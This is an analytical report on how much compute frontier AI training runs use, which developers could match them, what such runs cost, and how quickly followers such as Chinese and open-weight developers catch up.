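The largest training run with a public compute estimate is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and still listed no larger one in September 2026. The reason is probably secrecy more than a halt in growth. Epoch AI has no estimate of training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, three leading models of 2026.

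Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a model released a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. The size of data centres gives a second estimate for 2026. Amazon's campus in Indiana, among the largest of its time, had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. If the whole campus trained one model for 90 days at 35 percent utilisation, it would perform 1.3 × 10^27 operations in 16-bit arithmetic or 2.5 × 10^27 in 8-bit. The largest runs of 2026 were therefore probably one to three times the size of the 10^27 example.

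Developers don't always make each training run larger than the last. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although its total spending on research computing was growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had found that post-training, the stage after a model's long first pass over its data, gave larger improvements for the compute used, but under market pressure it did not have time to scale it up. GPT-4.5 had also disappointed. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

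GPT-5 used roughly an eighth as much training compute as Grok 4 but scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A developer can therefore lead without matching the largest training run, so the number of developers that can match it is a better measure of resources than of success.

### Who had enough chips at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five developers use, whether owned or rented. The table compares each developer's total with the 367,000 H100e that a 10^27 run needs in 16-bit arithmetic. It also gives the largest run each could finish in 90 days on half of its chips. The table lists xAI as SpaceXAI, the name it took after SpaceX bought it.

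| Developer | Million H100e, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Share needed for a 10^27 run | Largest 90-day run on half the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 21% | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 23% | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 31% | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 37% | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | 58% | 0.9 × 10^27 |

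The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed an electrical capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converted into chips. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's cloud bill, gave a similar result of 1.64 million H100e. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in understating that number, though the two large Amazon campuses that Anthropic uses account for 500,000 to 700,000 H100e alone.

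The figures for Google and Meta depend on how each company divides its chips. Perhaps 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind had 46 percent of those. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, but that half includes some of DeepMind's work, because companies pay for Gemini models through the cloud. Perhaps 1.7 million of Meta's 2.3 million H100e were running, and its AI laboratory used about half of those.

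No developer can put all its chips into one training run. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. But a developer can postpone experiments for three months, so half of its chips is a reasonable upper limit for a single run.

| Run size | H100e needed, 16-bit | H100e needed, 8-bit | Developers able to do it on half their chips |
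|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 184,000 | 93,000 | 5 |
| 10^27 | 367,000 | 186,000 | 4 in 16-bit, 5 in 8-bit |
| 2.5 × 10^27 | 919,000 | 464,000 | 0 in 16-bit, 4 in 8-bit |
| 10^28 | 3.7 million | 1.9 million | 0 |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic qualify for the 10^27 run even at the low end of their estimated ranges. Meta qualifies at its central estimate but not at the low end. In 16-bit arithmetic, xAI falls short only because a run is limited to half of a company's chips, a limit that may be too strict for a company that had few users to serve. xAI would also qualify if the run lasted 120 days instead of 90.

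At the end of 2025, no developer could have finished a run ten times larger, of 10^28 operations, in 90 days. Even in 8-bit arithmetic, it would have needed 1.9 million H100e, more than OpenAI's whole fleet. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Because newer chips give more computing per dollar, OpenAI should end 2026 with more than 5 million H100e. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. If its fleet grew as fast, it would have nearly 5 million H100e at the end of 2026. DeepMind would have about 4 million if its fleet grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips. Each of the three could then finish a run of 10^28 operations in 90 days on half its chips,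 if it trained in 8-bit arithmetic. Meta and xAI probably could not.

### Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers

A run of 10^27 operations would have taken about a tenth of the H100e that Microsoft owned at the end of 2025, or a fifth of Amazon's. Both companies rent out much of what they own but also train their own large models. Epoch AI describes these efforts as less mature than Google's or Meta's and doesn't know how much computing they use. Either company could probably match the largest run within a year by keeping some of its chips for itself as rental contracts end.

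It is harder to tell whether Chinese developers can train frontier systems. A training run of 10^27 operations would have taken a third of the AI computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, or a fifth if smuggled chips are included. No single company is known to have had that much.

Chinese developers' recorded training runs are far smaller than their hardware allows. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 5.8 × 10^24 and DeepSeek-V3.2 4.2 × 10^24. At the speeds assumed here, Qwen3-Max would have needed about 5,500 chips for 90 days. Alibaba's Zhangbei site has the equivalent of 130,000 H100 chips, enough to finish a run the size of Grok 4's in a little over four months. So Alibaba could probably have followed the leaders of 2025 within a year. ByteDance, which has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations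 and rents American chips from Oracle, might have done so too, as might Huawei, which makes its own chips.

Ten organisations could plausibly have matched a 10^27 run within a year: the five developers in the table, Microsoft, Amazon and these three Chinese companies. The evidence for the last five is much thinner. It shows that they had chips, or access to them, but not that they would have committed enough of them to one run.

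### What a run costs

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that hardware for the leading AI supercomputer will cost $200 billion in June 2030 if its cost keeps growing 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches the same figure for 2030 by starting from a smaller sum, investment in the largest training run, which has grown about threefold a year. That investment could level off at $30 billion if AI disappoints, or reach $1 trillion in a boom.

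Buying the 367,000 chips in the worked example would cost $13 billion at the price xAI paid for Colossus, about $35,000 a chip. Renting them for 90 days would cost $1.0 to $1.3 billion, since the run takes 794 million chip-hours and long-term rents in an August 2025 survey were $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour.

But few developers could rent so many chips on those terms. Large cloud contracts typically run for several years, and renting 367,000 chips at $1.30 an hour costs $4.2 billion for a single year. Short-notice capacity also became much more expensive in 2026. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and the price is about $4.50 an hour per H100e. At that price the 90-day run would cost $3.6 billion.

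Borrowing has let at least one developer spend well ahead of its revenue. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, when it announced $50 billion of investment in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt to that programme, and lenders arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. The number of organisations that can train frontier systems therefore depends partly on how many developers lenders will finance.

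### Renting moves developers in and out of the count

If developers could use only chips they owned, OpenAI and Anthropic would drop out, leaving Google, Meta, xAI and perhaps Microsoft and Amazon.

Renting out compute can also remove a developer from the count. If Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 had been in force at the end of 2025, xAI would have had about 360,000 H100e left, slightly fewer than a 10^27 run needs in 16-bit arithmetic, and Anthropic would have had almost 1.5 million. In fact, SpaceX was adding compute faster than it rented it out. By mid-2026 its own AI laboratory had about 1.1 million H100e, but the Google contract then took a quarter of that.

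Smaller companies can rent enough computing to train models at the level just below. Reflection AI, a start-up, pays SpaceX $150 million a month. If it gets the same price as Google, that buys about 46,000 H100e, enough for a run of about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Ineffable Intelligence, another new laboratory, rents from Google Cloud. FutureSearch forecasts that Ineffable will have 0.12 gigawatts of computing, assuming it stays independent and expands modestly. With late-2025 chips, that would be about 117,000 H100e, and a 90-day run on all of them would be smaller than Grok 4's training run. By the time Ineffable has that capacity, the largest runs will be many times larger.

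### Training across several sites

A developer with enough chips in total may not have enough in one place. In early June 2026 six sites had about 370,000 H100e or more, and their main users were Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. Google's largest site had 310,000, which is enough for a 10^27 run in 8-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit Google DeepMind would have to spread the run over two sites. If it couldn't, it would drop out of the count, even though Google owns more AI computing power than any other organisation.

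Spreading a training run across distant sites is difficult because the chips have to keep exchanging results, which requires either very fast links or training methods that synchronise less often. Developers may still have to do it for much larger runs. On Meta's Prometheus, the largest site in June, a run of 10^28 operations would take 435 days in 16-bit arithmetic and about 220 in 8-bit. Finishing it in 90 days in 16-bit would take five sixths of the combined computing power of the ten largest sites.

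If multi-site training works well, what a developer can train depends on how many chips it has across all its sites. That helps Google but does little for a small laboratory, which has too few chips in total.

### Public machines

Public supercomputers are too small to match the largest AI training runs. El Capitan, which does about 4.4 × 10^19 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, would take just over two years to do 10^27 operations at 35 percent utilisation. JUPITER, Europe's fastest machine, would take almost four years. LineShine, which matches JUPITER in low-precision arithmetic, would probably take about as long.

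Public supercomputers could handle a smaller training run of 10^25 operations, half of what GPT-4 took in 2023. El Capitan could finish it in eight days and JUPITER in two weeks. A government could train a model of that size by giving researchers a large part of one machine for a few months, so a count of the organisations able to reach a fixed level of compute would include several public ones. However, El Capitan is mainly used for nuclear weapons work, and machines shared among many scientific users seldom have weeks to spare for one job.

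### Models above fixed thresholds

Governments have begun to use training compute in their AI rules, so researchers have begun counting the models above certain thresholds. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models and another 22 that may have passed the threshold.

The 33 models came from only 12 organisations. OpenAI had trained eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia one each. Little more than two years after OpenAI released GPT-4, 12 organisations had trained models of at least about half its scale. Many of the compute estimates are rough. Where developers gave no details, Epoch AI worked backwards from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on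 average.

The largest training run on the same list was Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Only five other models with numerical estimates were within a factor of ten of it. All six came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, the five developers whose computing power Epoch AI now tracks. Meta's entry, Llama 4 Behemoth, was never released.

Forecasts of these counts rise steeply. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total computing power available for AI, assigned part of it to training, and divided that part among models of different sizes as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. The table gives its median forecast of the number of models above each threshold at the end of each year, with 90 percent intervals for 2028.

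| Threshold | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 (9–56) |
| 10^28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (0–8) |

Epoch AI used a different forecasting model and got similar numbers. It projected about 30 AI models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts rely on a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones. At least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 operations by May 2025, but only 156 of them counted as notable.

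### How many models come close to the largest

The forecast is very different when the threshold moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year to use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest, with no growth from 2025 to 2028. The actual numbers were 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

The flat forecast follows almost entirely from their assumptions. In their model, about 90 percent of each year's training compute goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The largest model itself takes a fraction that they call the "largest model share", and write as LMS. If the average model in the group is a fraction *m* as large as the largest, the number in the group is

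$$n \approx \frac{0.90}{\text{LMS} \times m}$$

The median largest model share (LMS) in the forecast is about 0.16. If sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a tenth of the largest and the largest, *m* is 0.39 and *n* is about 15. Total computing cancels out of the formula, so however fast AI grows, the count changes only if the largest model's share does.

The largest run's share of a year's training compute also limits how many developers can compete at the very top, which is how Kumar and Manning interpret it. If the largest run takes half of the compute, at most two runs can be that large, and if it takes 5 percent, at most 20 can. The historical figures vary too much to show a trend. The share was 46 percent in 2020 (GPT-3), 15 percent in 2022, 37 percent in 2023 (Gemini Ultra) and about 10 percent in 2024, which leaves room for two, six, two and ten runs respectively.

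Kumar and Manning gave more weight to low shares in their forecast because they expected more developers, such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral, to join the leaders. Only xAI had joined them by mid-2025. Mistral's largest recorded training run was about a twentieth the size of the run for xAI's Grok 3, and Inflection's was smaller still. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's more cautious forecast, the number of notable models with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest grows 11 percent a year and reaches 11 in 2030. The conservative scenario has three such models because only one or two developers keep investing, and the aggressive scenario has 56.

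A leading developer often trains several large models in a year, so even 15 models a year could come from six or seven developers.

### Why falling costs help both leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a given capability spreads while the same few developers keep reaching new ones first. They start from the performance *p* that a developer gets for an investment of *i* dollars:

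$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here *f_h* converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while *f_a* converts operations into performance and improves as training methods get better. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on the ImageNet test from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

As both functions improve, a given *p* requires less investment, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given investment buys a higher *p*, which they call the performance effect. If everyone benefits from the same improvements, a developer that spends more always has the higher *p*. Followers reach today's frontier after the leaders have moved past it.

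Their argument also implies how long followers should take. Suppose the cost of a given performance falls by a factor *e* each year, a follower spends 1/*R* as much as the leader, and the follower's budget grows by a factor *b* a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

$$L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln(e\,b)}$$

years. The paper's figures have chips doubling in performance per dollar every two years and the compute needed for image recognition halving every nine months. Together they make *e* about 3.6, close to the 3.8 a year of the ImageNet example. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would then be 1.8 years behind, or 1.2 years if its budget doubled every year.

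Several things can break the pattern. Where performance has a ceiling, followers catch up, as they did in reading handwritten digits, where programs have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s. Leaders may also keep their position after losing their technical advantage, because they already have the customers. In direct competition, such as trading, a small advantage may bring most of the reward. Leaders can also widen the gap by raising their spending faster than others or by keeping their best methods secret.

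### What happened in 2026

Consistent with the argument, leaders have reached new capability levels first. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have followed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months.

Open-weight models have been almost as close. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The lag was longer in narrower tests. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills in October, and its *Open-weight models* page gives about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months.

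The price of using a model of a given quality has also fallen by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. This is evidence about access for users, but only weak evidence about the cost of training.

Followers have caught up much faster than the formula suggests. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than seven months after Grok 4. It scored slightly higher on the index, 148.2 against 147.4, with about a ninetieth of the training compute. If methods improved only at the rate Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition, a developer using a ninetieth of the compute would be almost five years behind. Grok 4 may have been an unusually wasteful run, but Kimi K2.5 also came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months on about an eleventh of the compute, where the formula gives 2.6 years.

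Methods for training language models may be improving faster than those for image recognition did. Followers also don't have to repeat the leaders' failed experiments, and they can study published methods and released models. Some of the apparent speed may come from how it is measured, since developers can tune their models for public benchmarks, and the compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. None of these explanations requires followers to have chips comparable to the leaders'.

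By the spring of 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all had models that scored above xAI's Grok 4 on the index, and DeepSeek was one point below it. Including xAI, eight companies had matched or passed Grok 4's score. Three of the eight are Chinese, and their recorded training runs all used less than 4 × 10^25 operations, so a count based on chips would have left out at least Moonshot and Z.ai.

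Many more organisations can use a model with a given capability than can train one. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5, so any company with enough chips to run it can use a model at Grok 4's level without training its own.
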